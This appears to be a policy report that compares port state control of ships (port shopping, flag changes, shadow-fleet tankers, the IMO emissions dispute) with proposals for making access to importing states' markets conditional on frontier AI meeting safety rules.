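A port can inspect only the ships that enter it, so the simplest way for owners to escape a strict port is to keep their ships on routes that avoid it. They can also change a ship's flag or the company that owns it. Governments have ways round the system too, and a powerful one can stop the others from adopting a rule, which leaves ports with no rule to enforce.

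### Choosing an easier port

Suppose a detention would cost an owner $500,000 in repairs and lost time, and the ship earns $30,000 a day. If the chance of detention at the nearest port is 10%, the expected cost is $50,000, and a two-day detour to avoid it isn't worthwhile. If detention is certain, even a 16-day detour is worthwhile. The worst ships therefore have the most reason to look for an easier port. Regional agreements, which ports signed partly so that strict ones wouldn't lose trade, make the nearest easier port much further away.

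Sharing inspections also creates a loophole. Members of a regional group count each other's inspections, so a lenient inspection at one port postpones the next one everywhere in the region. In the Tokyo region, a standard-risk ship that passes in a lenient port can expect no routine inspection elsewhere for at least five months. Some members, such as Viet Nam, detain almost no ships, so owners could exploit this loophole, but inspection totals can't show how many do.

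### What fishing vessels did when more ports closed

The best evidence on port shopping comes from fishing. A container ship has to deliver its cargo where the customers are, but a fishing vessel can land its catch in any port with a buyer, or pass it to a carrier vessel. *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* attributes the persistence of the illegal fish trade largely to gains that far exceed the risk of penalties. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves* (2026) cites estimates that fishers land at least one in five wild-caught ocean fish illegally.

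The Port State Measures Agreement, a treaty of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, has been in force since 2016. Its parties must name the ports that foreign fishing vessels may use, inspect vessels there to a common standard and turn away those that have fished illegally. It now covers more than 100 countries, including China and the 27 EU members.

Selig, Wabnitz and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging port state measures to combat illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing*, used satellite data from the five years before and after the treaty took effect to see how high-seas fishing vessels of more than 300 gross tons responded. Between 2016 and 2021, the average distance to the nearest port in a non-party state nearly doubled, according to *More scrutiny of domestic fishing fleets at ports*, an account by the lead author's institute, the Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions. The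 share of the catch landed in party states also doubled. The researchers had to estimate catches from engine power and hours spent fishing.

Both results follow partly from the way the researchers counted. When a state joins the treaty, its ports stop being non-party ports, so the distance to the nearest remaining one can grow even if no vessel changes course. Similarly, a vessel that lands its fish at the same port every year starts to count as landing in a party state once that state joins. The distance figure measures the fuel and days at sea that evasion requires, but doesn't measure how many vessels evade. By that measure, the treaty has done what its members wanted, because a vessel seeking a non-party port now has to travel much further.

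But many vessels don't need to go further, because they can land their fish as domestic vessels, and the treaty's inspection rules are written for foreign ones. Under Article 20, a state's controls on its own fleet should be as effective as those on foreign vessels, but they don't have to be the same. Domestic vessels made 45% of port visits by the high-seas fleet in 2015 and 66% in 2021. The share of the estimated catch landed at domestic ports rose from 31% in 2016 to 46% in 2021.

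Some of this growth may be innocent, since governments also build up their own fleets for other reasons. The figures on vessels that changed flag are more suspicious. Among these, Selig and colleagues found a 30% increase in visits to party states' ports by vessels shifting to domestic flags after the treaty took effect. They describe three ways to avoid the rules for foreign vessels:

- A vessel takes the flag of the port state before it unloads.
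- A fishing vessel and the carrier that collects its catch both fly the flag of the state where the carrier will land it.
- A vessel registers in an overseas territory of a party that treats such vessels as its own.

The Pew Charitable Trusts commissioned separate studies that scored port states for the risk of accepting illegal fish, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The average fell from 2.40 in 2017 to 2.25 in 2023, or about 6%, and both parties and non-parties to the treaty improved. One of the 16 indicators is whether the state has joined the treaty, so a state lowers its score just by joining. The part of the score that reflects which vessels visit fell by only 3%. High-risk vessels still tend to visit states with weak rules or enforcement, and ports in Asia and the Near East are the most exposed.

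The improvement among non-parties suggests that bad vessels didn't just move to the remaining open ports, since that should have made those ports look worse. A likely reason for the improvement is that the regional bodies that manage high-seas fishing have brought in similar port rules, which bind their members whether or not they have joined the treaty. Thirteen of the largest bodies now have such rules, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *1 international treaty has helped fight illegal fishing for a decade* (2026).

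The fishing evidence mostly shows that evasion is getting harder, rather than that port controls are failing. The weak point is the special treatment of domestic vessels. In the Pew data, which cover coastal fishing as well as the high seas, foreign vessels made less than 3% of all port visits in 2023. The world's ten busiest fishing ports are all in China, and Chinese vessels made more than 99% of the visits to them. A treaty aimed at foreign vessels can't do much in those ports unless the government also inspects its own fleet properly.

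### New flags and new owners

Merchant ships change flags too, and a better flag can lower a ship's risk rating without any repairs. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) tracks 1,715 large merchant ships from launch until they were scrapped or sank between 2000 and 2019. The average ship had 2.7 flags and 3.3 registered owners over a 23-year life. As ships aged, they tended to move to flags whose states had ratified fewer conventions. Owners were also more likely to switch to a flag of convenience when freight rates were low, which suggests that they did it to save money.

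The registered owner is usually a company that owns one ship and nothing else. In September 2020 this was true of about 90% of the registered owners of the world's larger ships. If such a ship causes an oil spill, the company the victims can sue may have no assets apart from a wreck, while the parent group keeps its other ships.

Detentions seem to prompt some of these changes. In the three months after a detention, a ship was 1.7 percentage points more likely to get a new registered owner but only 1.0 point more likely to get a new ultimate owner, so some ships probably moved to a new company within the same group. Judging by the averages, a ship in the sample got a new registered owner in roughly 2.5% of three-month periods. The increase is therefore large in relative terms, but the great majority of detained ships kept their owner.

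Vuillemey treats the exact timing of a detention as close to random and concludes that owners were protecting themselves against liability. Another possible explanation is that an owner who has decided to sell an old ship stops maintaining it, and the neglect leads to a detention shortly before the sale.

These manoeuvres probably work better against courts than against ports. A ship keeps the same IMO number for life, whatever its name, flag or owner, so its detentions stay on its record. An inspector can detain a ship without finding out who really owns it. The Paris MoU also rates the company that runs the ship rather than the one that owns it on paper, so a new shell company doesn't remove the extra risk points. A new operator might remove them, and ships also changed operators more often after detentions.

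Ports have much less power over a ship on its way to be scrapped. Almost all the ships in the sample ended up on beaches in Bangladesh, India or Pakistan, where workers take them apart by hand, at some risk to their lives, and toxic waste runs into the sea. Many shipping companies prefer not to be seen sending ships there, so they sell them to a "cash buyer", a small company that specialises in old ships. The ship gets a new name, owner and flag for its last voyage.

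In the early 2000s, almost no ships changed flag shortly before being scrapped. By 2019, 55% of scrapped ships had done so in their last three months. Of these, 60% switched to the flag of Palau, whose register was a tiny fraction of the world fleet.

Since the end of 2018, EU law has required large ships flying member states' flags to be recycled at approved yards, but an owner can avoid the rule by moving the ship to a non-EU registry. The threat of detention or a ban doesn't deter a cash buyer who buys a ship for scrap, because the ship will never trade again and the only port it still has to enter is in a country that wants its steel.

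### Tankers that sail past

The chairman and secretary-general of the Paris MoU warned in the introduction to its 2025 report about ships that pass through members' coastal waters without calling at a port. These ships may be in poor condition, but port inspectors can't check them.

Many of these are tankers, often called the shadow fleet, that carry oil from countries under sanctions, mainly Russia, Iran and Venezuela. A tanker can load near St Petersburg, sail past Estonia, Finland, Sweden and Denmark, and unload in India without entering a port in any of the countries it passes. Foreign ships have a right of passage through coastal waters and international straits, so a state has much weaker powers over a ship passing by than its wide powers to exclude ships from its ports.

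Estimates of the fleet's size range from several hundred tankers to well over a thousand, depending on which sanctions and which kinds of concealment the analyst counts. By December 2025 the EU had barred almost 600 ships from its ports and from services such as insurance. The port ban has little immediate effect on a tanker that wasn't going to call at an EU port anyway, but it makes it harder for the owner to return the ship to ordinary trade later. Losing European insurers and brokers also makes the ship more expensive to run.

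Sanctions have also made honest registration harder. Panama and other registries have struck off sanctioned tankers, and some owners have responded by falsely claiming a flag. They say the ship is registered in a state that never registered it or has already removed it, and they present forged certificates, sometimes from a sham registry that exists only as a website. No government has surveyed the ship, and it may have no valid insurance for a cargo spill. The Paris MoU names false flags and fraudulent certificates as a problem that needs cooperation between regions. In October 2025 the committee of the Tokyo MOU discussed the growing number of such ships and agreed to adopt measures against them and to run an inspection campaign on oil-spill insurance certificates.

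A false flag has one big disadvantage for the owner. In law, a ship without a genuine flag has no nationality, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets any state's warships board it to check. Some coastal states have used this opening:

- In April 2025 the Estonian navy stopped the Kiwala, a sanctioned tanker without a valid flag that was heading for a Russian port. Inspectors found dozens of deficiencies, and Estonia let the ship go about two weeks later.
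- In May 2025 Estonia tried to stop another tanker, the Jaguar. The crew refused to cooperate, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace, and the tanker carried on into Russian waters.
- In September 2025 French forces boarded the Boracay off France's Atlantic coast. Prosecutors charged the captain with failing to obey orders, but the tanker was on its way again within about a week.
- In January 2026 the French navy boarded the Grinch in the Mediterranean. France released it the following month, after the owner had paid a fine.

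The Kiwala case came closest to ordinary port state control, because inspectors held the ship until somebody dealt with its faults. But each boarding takes a naval operation, while a port inspection takes one or two officers walking up a gangway. In three of these four cases the ship lost some time and then went back to sea, and in the other it lost nothing.

Owners can also remove this ground for boarding by registering their ships in Russia, as some have done. The ship then has a real flag state, and boarding it could lead to a confrontation with Russia.

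These tankers do enter ports at both ends of the voyage. Indian and Chinese inspectors can detain them, like any other ship, for a broken fire pump. But European sanctions aren't among the rules that port state control enforces, and a government that wants cheap oil has no reason to add them.

### Russia, out of one group and in another

The other members suspended Russia's maritime authority from the Paris MoU on 20 May 2022, three months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension still has no end date. Russia remains a full member of the Tokyo MOU. Russian officials attended the October 2025 meeting in Hong Kong where the committee discussed fraudulent flags. Russia also hosts the region's inspection database, APCIS, in a Moscow data centre under its Ministry of Transport.

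The Paris group seems to have responded mainly by cutting connections. APCIS used to link directly to THETIS, the Paris database, but the Tokyo MOU now lists that link as "temporarily suspended". APCIS's links to four other regions' databases still work. Inspectors in Europe and Asia can still find each other's results through public sources such as Equasis, so the practical loss is probably small. Tokyo members have a working group on a backup for APCIS, though the annual report doesn't connect this with the war.

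Russia's suspension from the Paris MoU had little effect on its trade, because membership was not what gave Russian ships access to European ports. Governments closed those ports to Russian-flagged ships through separate sanctions, with some exceptions. Paris members could still inspect the Russian ships that came, and between 2023 and 2025 they inspected Russian-flagged ships 83 times and detained them five times. Port state control doesn't need the flag state's cooperation, so it can continue when relations break down.

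Russia's Baltic and northern ports load many of the tankers that then sail along European coasts, and Russian inspectors are best placed to find the ships' faults before departure. Whether or not those inspectors were thorough before 2022, the Paris members can no longer hold them to a common inspection commitment.

Asian members haven't followed the Paris group in expelling Russia, probably because several of them trade heavily with it and because a regional inspection scheme with a gap along Russia's Pacific coast would be worse at catching substandard ships. The episode suggests that this kind of group can expel a great power, but that expulsion won't hurt the country much if other groups still admit it and its main customers don't take part.

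### The rule the United States held up

Russia stays outside one group's common rules. In the dispute over shipping's greenhouse gas emissions, a great power kept a rule from coming into force.

In April 2025 governments at IMO approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, with 63 states voting in favour. It would have limited the emissions from each unit of energy in a ship's fuel and charged ships that exceeded the limits. The framework was an amendment to MARPOL, so once it was in force, ports could have checked foreign ships against it, including those of states that objected.

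The United States had already walked out of the April talks. *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025), a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, says the US warned other governments then that it might take "reciprocal measures". In August four cabinet secretaries attacked the framework as a global carbon tax in the *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, published by the US Department of Commerce. Just before the adoption meeting in October, the US government said it was considering measures against states that backed the framework, including visa restrictions, sanctions, port fees and limits on access to American ports. President Trump denounced the plan on social media. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reported threats of tariffs and growing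 complaints of bullying.

Delegates never voted on the framework itself. Brazil asked for a vote on adoption, but Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year. IMO's rules require procedural motions to be voted on first, as the campaign group Seas At Risk explained in *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). China was among the countries that had supported the framework in April but voted for the delay, as Lloyd's List reported in *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. Greece and Cyprus, two EU members with large shipping interests, abstained.

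It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed. Some delegates told Argus that the result owed more to "outside pressures" than to concerns about the text. But Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own reasons to oppose a charge on fuel emissions, and some shipping nations worried about the cost. The motion to delay passed by only eight votes, so it would have failed if five of its supporters had voted against it. The threats could therefore have decided the result by swaying only a few governments.

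The Maritime Executive notes that even after a vote to adopt the framework, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn the decision by objecting in writing. Open registries hold more than half of that tonnage, so they can strongly affect whether stricter rules take effect. But they don't act as a bloc. Liberia opposed the framework, while the Marshall Islands has long campaigned for a charge on emissions. Vuillemey points out that companies in the United States manage both registries. If that gives Washington influence over them, it evidently hasn't been enough to change the Marshall Islands' position.

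The framework remained the main negotiating text after the next round of talks, which ended on 1 May 2026. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, reported that governments also agreed to keep considering rival proposals, some of which would drop the carbon price. The US State Department said that Liberia, Panama, Saudi Arabia and Argentina had backed this. IMO planned to resume the adjourned adoption session on 4 December, according to its *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026).

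It never did. Governments met in London from 30 November, remained deadlocked, and settled for the outline of a weaker package as the basis for new talks in April 2027. These are the main changes, as described in Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026):

| | Framework approved in April 2025 | Outline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
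| Emission limits | Two tiers, with targets from 2028 to 2035 | One tier that later splits into two, with no date or targets yet |
| Ships over the limit | Pay, with the price depending on the tier they miss | Pay, or invest in projects that cut shipping emissions |
| Where the money goes | A fund that helps developing countries, among others | Partly into investments that may earn the shipping company a return |
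| Earliest entry into force | 2027 | 2029 |

Arsenio Dominguez, IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to force a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reported his argument that a divided decision would make it harder to write the guidelines and set up the verification that the rules need. His concern is reasonable, because ports would have to apply the charge to American ships and to ships carrying American cargo, and a port state that expected retaliation might quietly decide not to. But most governments still wanted the original design, as *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (World Resources Institute, 2026) emphasised, and a handful have now held it up twice. Waiting for unity lets those few governments block it, even though IMO's voting rules give them no veto.

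The United States threatened port fees and limits on port access, which hurt because ships need American ports. Port states use the same kind of power to enforce common rules, but a large market can also use it to punish other states for supporting such rules. This matters for AI because many leading developers are also based in the United States.

But American pressure hasn't removed every carbon charge on ships. Since 2024 the EU has included shipping in its emissions trading system, which charges for half the emissions of a voyage between an EU port and a port elsewhere. The EU gave way when the United States and China objected to a similar charge on long-haul flights, but it has kept the one on ships. According to Gao, the shipowners' association wants a global system to replace regional charges so that owners don't pay twice for the same emissions. Each delay to a global system in London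 leaves owners under the European rule, which is enforced in European ports.

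## Who has proposed conditional market access for AI, and how would it work?

Ports mostly enforce rules that governments have already agreed at the IMO or the ILO. No treaty sets comparable technical standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anyone who wants importing states to enforce AI rules as ports do therefore has to explain who would write those rules.

The fullest proposal is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). Two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft, and most of the others at universities and research institutes. The paper proposes that states set up an International AI Organization to write minimum safety standards and check whether each state makes its developers follow them. The organisation would certify whole states rather than companies or models, an approach called jurisdictional certification. Its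 members would then ban imports of AI products from uncertified states.

The proposal covers only civilian AI. It leaves out systems that governments build under their own authority for military or intelligence work, on the expectation that arms control will take much longer. The proposal also notes that companies do most of the leading research. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, against about $3 billion from the US government.

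### How a state would earn certification

The authors sketch one possible set of standards, under which a state would license three things:

- **Frontier models.** Before training a model with more than, say, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a developer would give the regulator details of its data, methods and hardware. The developer or an outside body would also assess the model's risks.
- **Developers.** A company training such models would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
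- **Large data centres**, for example those with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Their operators would account for the chips they buy, refuse to serve unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

The thresholds would need regular updating, since better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation.

A state could pass these laws and then ignore them, so the organisation would also assess whether the state's regulator gets results. States that can't afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their developers for them, though the states would still have to impose the penalties themselves.

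This is a little like a flag state delegating its surveys to a classification society. One advantage is that the state chooses the inspector, whereas in shipping the shipowner does. But the organisation would partly be judging its own work when it decided whether to certify such a state.

### What members would refuse to trade

The import ban would cover chatbots and other AI services, as well as any goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state. In one version, any AI used to develop a product must have been trained in a certified state, so a member would have to turn away a medicine that chemists had designed with a model trained in an uncertified state.

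Port inspectors have a much narrower job, since they check the ship without asking what software the factory used to design the cargo. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They point to certified timber, which auditors follow through every company that handles it, but a medicine carries no trace of the AI model used to develop it. Applying the ban only to AI services would be much easier.

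Members could also refuse to export advanced chips and models to uncertified states. This would put pressure on states that hardly export any AI and so have little to lose from an import ban.

### Making enforcement the default

Governments often fail to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because they would lose trade and would rather leave the punishment to others. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying a state only if it imposes the trade restrictions.

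Suppose Canada, Japan and Brazil are certified, and Brazil keeps buying cheap AI services from an uncertified state. Brazil would lose its certification, and its developers would lose their customers in Canada and Japan. A government would then need to make a political effort to avoid enforcing the rules.

Port state control has nothing this strong. The no-more-favourable-treatment clauses oblige port states to apply the conventions to ships of non-parties, but a state that fails to do so keeps its own ships' access to foreign ports. Viet Nam, for example, detains almost no foreign ships, and its own ships face no penalty for this.

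A 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties enforced through trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. This supports conditional market access for AI, although governments may accept such enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

### The authors' own reservations

Trager and colleagues expect that states would need more political will to launch this stronger version than one that only asks members to restrict trade. They also warn that the exit of a few key markets could reduce the agreement to its weaker form or end it. If a large market left, the other members would have to cut off its products or lose their own certification. A country that traded mainly with the departing state might prefer to leave too, which would make membership less valuable to the rest.

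The delay to the IMO's emissions framework is a reason to take seriously the risk that a powerful country could hold up an agreement. Governments had approved the draft framework, but after threats from the United States they narrowly voted to postpone adopting it. The United States would be even harder to replace in an AI agreement, because it is a very large market and many leading developers are based there.

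Monitoring could also spread the technology it is meant to control. Inspectors who examine how a developer trains its models may learn valuable secrets, and they could pass these on or hackers could steal them. States might use inspections to spy on rivals, as some are believed to have done through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

This is one of the main reasons for certifying states. Each host government would inspect its own developers, and the international body would see much less. But importing states would then have to trust the host government, and ports began inspecting ships because they couldn't trust flag states.

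Even so, some secrets would be hard to keep. Suppose an American company found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation. The organisation would need to know this to set its thresholds properly, but the US government wouldn't want to share it. The paper suggests borrowing methods from the IAEA, which lets governments brief a few trusted officials in private. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining why it is necessary. The paper acknowledges that these methods would ease the problem but not fully solve it.

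The great powers agree less about AI than about aviation or nuclear weapons, so a UN body might become deadlocked. Alternatives include an independent non-profit organisation or a small group of like-minded states that others join later. A small group could start sooner but would have less legitimacy.

Chinese institutions are likely to object to such a group. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for a UN-centred framework and criticises export controls as a product of zero-sum thinking. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Trager's co-authors, co-led the programme behind the report with a Chinese scientist.

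In 2023 Trager and colleagues hoped that governments could agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. They noted that 52 governments had negotiated the 1944 convention on civil aviation in about a month. The AI summits since then have produced voluntary statements and commitments, several of which the World Internet Conference lists. None of the summits has created the proposed organisation.

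### Judging the state or the ship

Under port state control, a bad flag adds a point or two to a ship's risk score, but inspectors judge the ship itself, so they can clear a sound ship from Cameroon and detain a rusty one from Denmark. Under the Trager proposal, whether a product gets in at all depends on the host state's status.

The Paris MoU's figures give a rough idea of the mistakes this could cause. About one in six inspections of Black List ships leads to detention, so ports that barred those flags would have turned away about five ships that inspectors let sail for every one they detained. The ports would also have admitted the ships involved in about 80% of detentions, because those ships sailed under other flags.

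A ban might have pushed some of those registries to reform, but the figures can't measure that effect. The case for relying on the host state is also stronger in AI than in shipping. A regulator there can see how a developer trains a model and step in before the model exists, whereas an importing state usually sees only the finished product.

Trager and colleagues cite the IMO as a precedent because it audits how well states carry out its conventions. But these audits have little effect on whether a ship can trade, which depends mainly on what inspectors find on board. Aviation and finance offer closer precedents.

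### Foreign regulators in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees aviation and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses whether regulators in countries whose airlines want to fly to the United States meet ICAO standards. It doesn't assess the airlines themselves, but it can bar all of a country's airlines if the regulator falls short.

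In practice the penalty is often milder. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but couldn't add new ones. The restriction lasted until September 2023. It applied to well-run airlines too, which gave them a reason to press their government to fix the regulator.

Other large markets also use ICAO's standards. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict, and the EU has a similar rule. ICAO can therefore influence states without punishing them itself. It also helps states that fail to meet its standards. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

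According to Trager and colleagues, the number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Aircraft, navigation and weather forecasting also improved greatly, so ICAO doesn't account for the whole decline. The record does show that flying can be very safe under national regulators that check one another to some extent.

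### The lists of the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors review a country's laws and use 11 defined outcomes to judge whether they work in practice. The FATF can put countries with weak controls on its grey list or, in the worst cases, its black list. Banks elsewhere then tend to look more closely at customers and payments from those countries.

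The FATF's grey list is similar to a poor flag rating because it makes business slower and more expensive without forbidding it. But FATF assessors judge a country's institutions, while the Paris MoU counts how many of a flag's ships inspectors have detained. A new AI organisation would have to start with the FATF's method, since it would have no inspection records to count.

Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But they add that nobody can measure money laundering well, so it is hard to say whether it has fallen. An AI organisation could have the same problem if states passed the required laws and opened the required offices but their developers carried on much as before.

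Some critics of flags of convenience now want the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to get involved in shipping. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines how better oversight of ship registries could make sanctions harder to evade. Lloyd's List reported that RUSI recommended the FATF press flag states to improve. Strict states can't inspect tankers that avoid their ports, so pressure on the registering country may be the only option left.

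### One foreign model under each design

The table compares the parts of port state control with two possible systems for AI. In one, importing states would test foreign models themselves. The other is jurisdictional certification.

| In shipping | If importing states tested models | Under Trager and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | A model, or a service that runs on it | Any product with AI in its supply chain |
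| Flag state | Host state, as one sign of risk | Host state, as the deciding factor |
| Port | The importing state's market | The markets of all certified states |
| Ship's certificate | A safety report from the developer or its regulator | The host state's certification |
| Detention | No sales until the developer fixes a serious fault | None by the importing state; the host state's regulator must act |
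| Ban | Exclusion of a developer after repeated serious faults | Exclusion of every developer in the state |

Suppose a developer in a state with no AI regulator offers a model to a Japanese drug company. If Japan followed the example of port state control, its regulator would look up the developer's record, give it extra risk points for its host state and test the model. If the testers found that the model would explain how to make a dangerous pathogen once they had reworded the question a few times, Japan would halt sales. The developer would fix the fault, and the regulator would test the model again before allowing sales to resume. Other members could rely on Japan's results. If the developer's models kept failing, all the members would ban the developer.

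Under jurisdictional certification, Japan would keep the model out without testing it, even if it was safe, because the host state has no certification. The developer could lobby its government to set up a regulator, or it could move abroad. But moving might not help the existing model if the rule concerned where the developer had trained it. A shipowner who changes flags, by contrast, gets the new flag's rating immediately.

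Suppose the host state is certified but its regulator misses the pathogen problem. Japan would admit the model and, once someone found the fault, would have to ask the host state to act. The organisation could threaten to withdraw certification, but withdrawal would shut out every developer in the country, so it probably wouldn't do that to the United States or China over a single model. Port states have penalties that fit a single bad ship, but the Trager proposal would leave penalties for a single model to the host state.

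Neither design has an exact equivalent of detention. A ship held in Rotterdam can't earn money anywhere, but a model that Japan has suspended can still serve customers in other countries, so suspension is closer to turning a ship away from a single port.

States could combine the two approaches by letting certification count towards a lighter check, as a White List flag does for ships. Trager and colleagues allow for a similar arrangement, in which leading states run their own checks on foreign developers alongside the organisation's. They warn that other governments would resent such checks as an attempt to apply domestic law abroad. Certification would also benefit a developer's home state less if the developer's products still faced tests at every border.

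### Certified services instead of certified states

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose a coalition of democracies that would take "digital border measures against uncertified agentic services", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. They argue that AI keeps getting cheaper while the human time needed to check its work does not, so companies profit by using systems that nobody has properly checked. Countries are tempted to do the same if they fear that rivals will pull ahead. A large shared market could change these incentives by making verified safety a condition of sale.

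Catalini and colleagues' proposal is closer to port state control, because it would certify the service rather than the state. It would replace much of the inspector's work with cryptographic records, which could show which version of a model ran and what it did. These records would be harder to forge than a ship's logbook, but they wouldn't show that the model was safe, so somebody would still have to test that version first. The proposal takes up only a few paragraphs of a long paper and doesn't explain who would issue certificates or how a state would block an uncertified service.

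### What importing states could do by themselves

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, start with the businesses that use AI. They call countries that mostly adapt models made elsewhere "deployer states", and argue that these countries can regulate their own hospitals, banks and software companies without help from abroad. They expect this market to have many fairly small firms, which would have less power to resist regulators than big developers. Firms that follow the rules would also have a reason to report competitors that don't.

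A port state would be doing something similar if it told local cargo owners which ships they could hire. Regulating the local firm avoids a direct fight with a foreign developer, but that firm can't fix every fault in a model it didn't build. Hacker and colleagues accept that the developer must act on some risks, and that only a few governments are strong enough to enforce their rules abroad.

They advise the rest to form coalitions in international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. A standard written there can gain legal force if a large market adopts it, as the EU's AI Act allows. Smaller states could then help write the rules, though they would still depend on the EU or another large market to enforce them.

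Becoming a developer state instead would be very expensive. Private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, which concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match American spending. Some importing states may also fear losing frontier AI more than admitting unsafe models. Forethought, a research organisation, has asked how middle powers can guarantee their access to frontier AI. A government worried about losing access will be slow to threaten a ban of its own.

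### Treaty drafts that would shut out non-parties

The most severe trade measures appear in proposals to stop the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid its parties from building superintelligence. Only parties could own or operate the chips and factories that might lead to it without supervision.

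In a separate post about countries that don't join, MIRI also proposes import bans on AI services developed there. Developers in those countries would save money by skipping safety measures and could undercut competitors in party states, who would then lobby their governments not to join. Shipping treaties apply the same standards to non-parties' ships for much the same reason, but they let in ships that meet the standards. MIRI's ban would apply to a non-party's services however safe they were.

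An import ban is only a supporting measure in this plan. A badly maintained ship is mainly a danger where it sails, so keeping it out of port protects the harbour and some of the coast. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a developer could endanger everyone without selling anything. The draft therefore relies mainly on denying chips to non-parties. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it also provides for sanctions and asset restrictions, and allows for targeted cyber and military operations by states as a last resort.

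Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the published version of the proposal, that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. Minimum safety standards should be easier to agree on than a halt, because developers could keep selling their products.

### Are AI havens a threat or a benefit?

In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) used the example of flags of convenience to warn that AI developers would shop for lax jurisdictions, as wealthy people do for tax havens. He imagined a company that wants to sell election disinformation. It sets up a holding company in Bermuda, licenses an algorithm from Ireland, buys data from a country with weak privacy laws, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. He argued that if shipowners can play states off against each other with huge,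 easily tracked vessels, AI developers should find it even easier with software.

His example would be hard for jurisdictional certification to handle, because every country in the chain would need certification and an importing state would first have to discover the chain. Testing the product avoids some of this difficulty, just as a port inspector can detain a ship without knowing who really owns it. Nussbaum expected governments to rely on large technology companies, whistleblowers and journalists, as they do against money laundering, and admitted that the effort "may not work very well".

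In July 2025 an article on the website Human Progress welcomed the same prospect. It argued that governments, like restaurants, serve people better when they have to compete, and that licensing protects established companies from new ones. It recommended Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups. As a warning to the United States, it noted that the American share of the world's merchant fleet had fallen from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57%.

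Measuring from the 1950s exaggerates the decline, because wartime shipbuilding had left the United States with an unusually large fleet. Much of the article's case also concerns low taxes and quick company registration, which have little to do with AI safety. Estonia, for example, has to apply the EU's AI rules as a member state.

But an open registry needn't be a bad one. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* (2025), a law article, finds that worries about whether open registries can control foreign-owned ships have largely subsided. The big registries' European inspection records mostly support this, though Cameroon's and Tanzania's don't.

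Human Progress leaves out port inspections. Ships under these flags have faced organised inspections in Europe since 1982, and a registry with poor results risks losing its best customers. We therefore can't judge from shipping how well havens would behave if nobody checked what came out of them.

It does suggest that states can compete on tax and service while their customers abroad insist on safety. Under jurisdictional certification, El Salvador could keep its zero tax rate, but it would need a working AI regulator before its developers could sell to members. If importing states tested models instead, a Salvadoran developer with a sound product could sell it even if El Salvador had no such regulator.

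## What can importing states already do to foreign AI developers?

The EU can already keep a foreign AI model off its market without the host state's consent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had this power over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 under the AI Act, a 2024 law on the sale and use of AI. Of the laws now in force, the Act comes closest to port state control, because regulators judge the model and its developer rather than the country they come from. The Commission hasn't excluded a model yet. Several other governments have blocked foreign AI services, mostly over privacy or security.

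### Whom the EU law reaches

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to Article 2 as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. It also applies to companies abroad that provide or use AI systems whose output people use in the EU. Supplying a model for free still counts if it is part of a commercial activity, according to the legal definition quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*.

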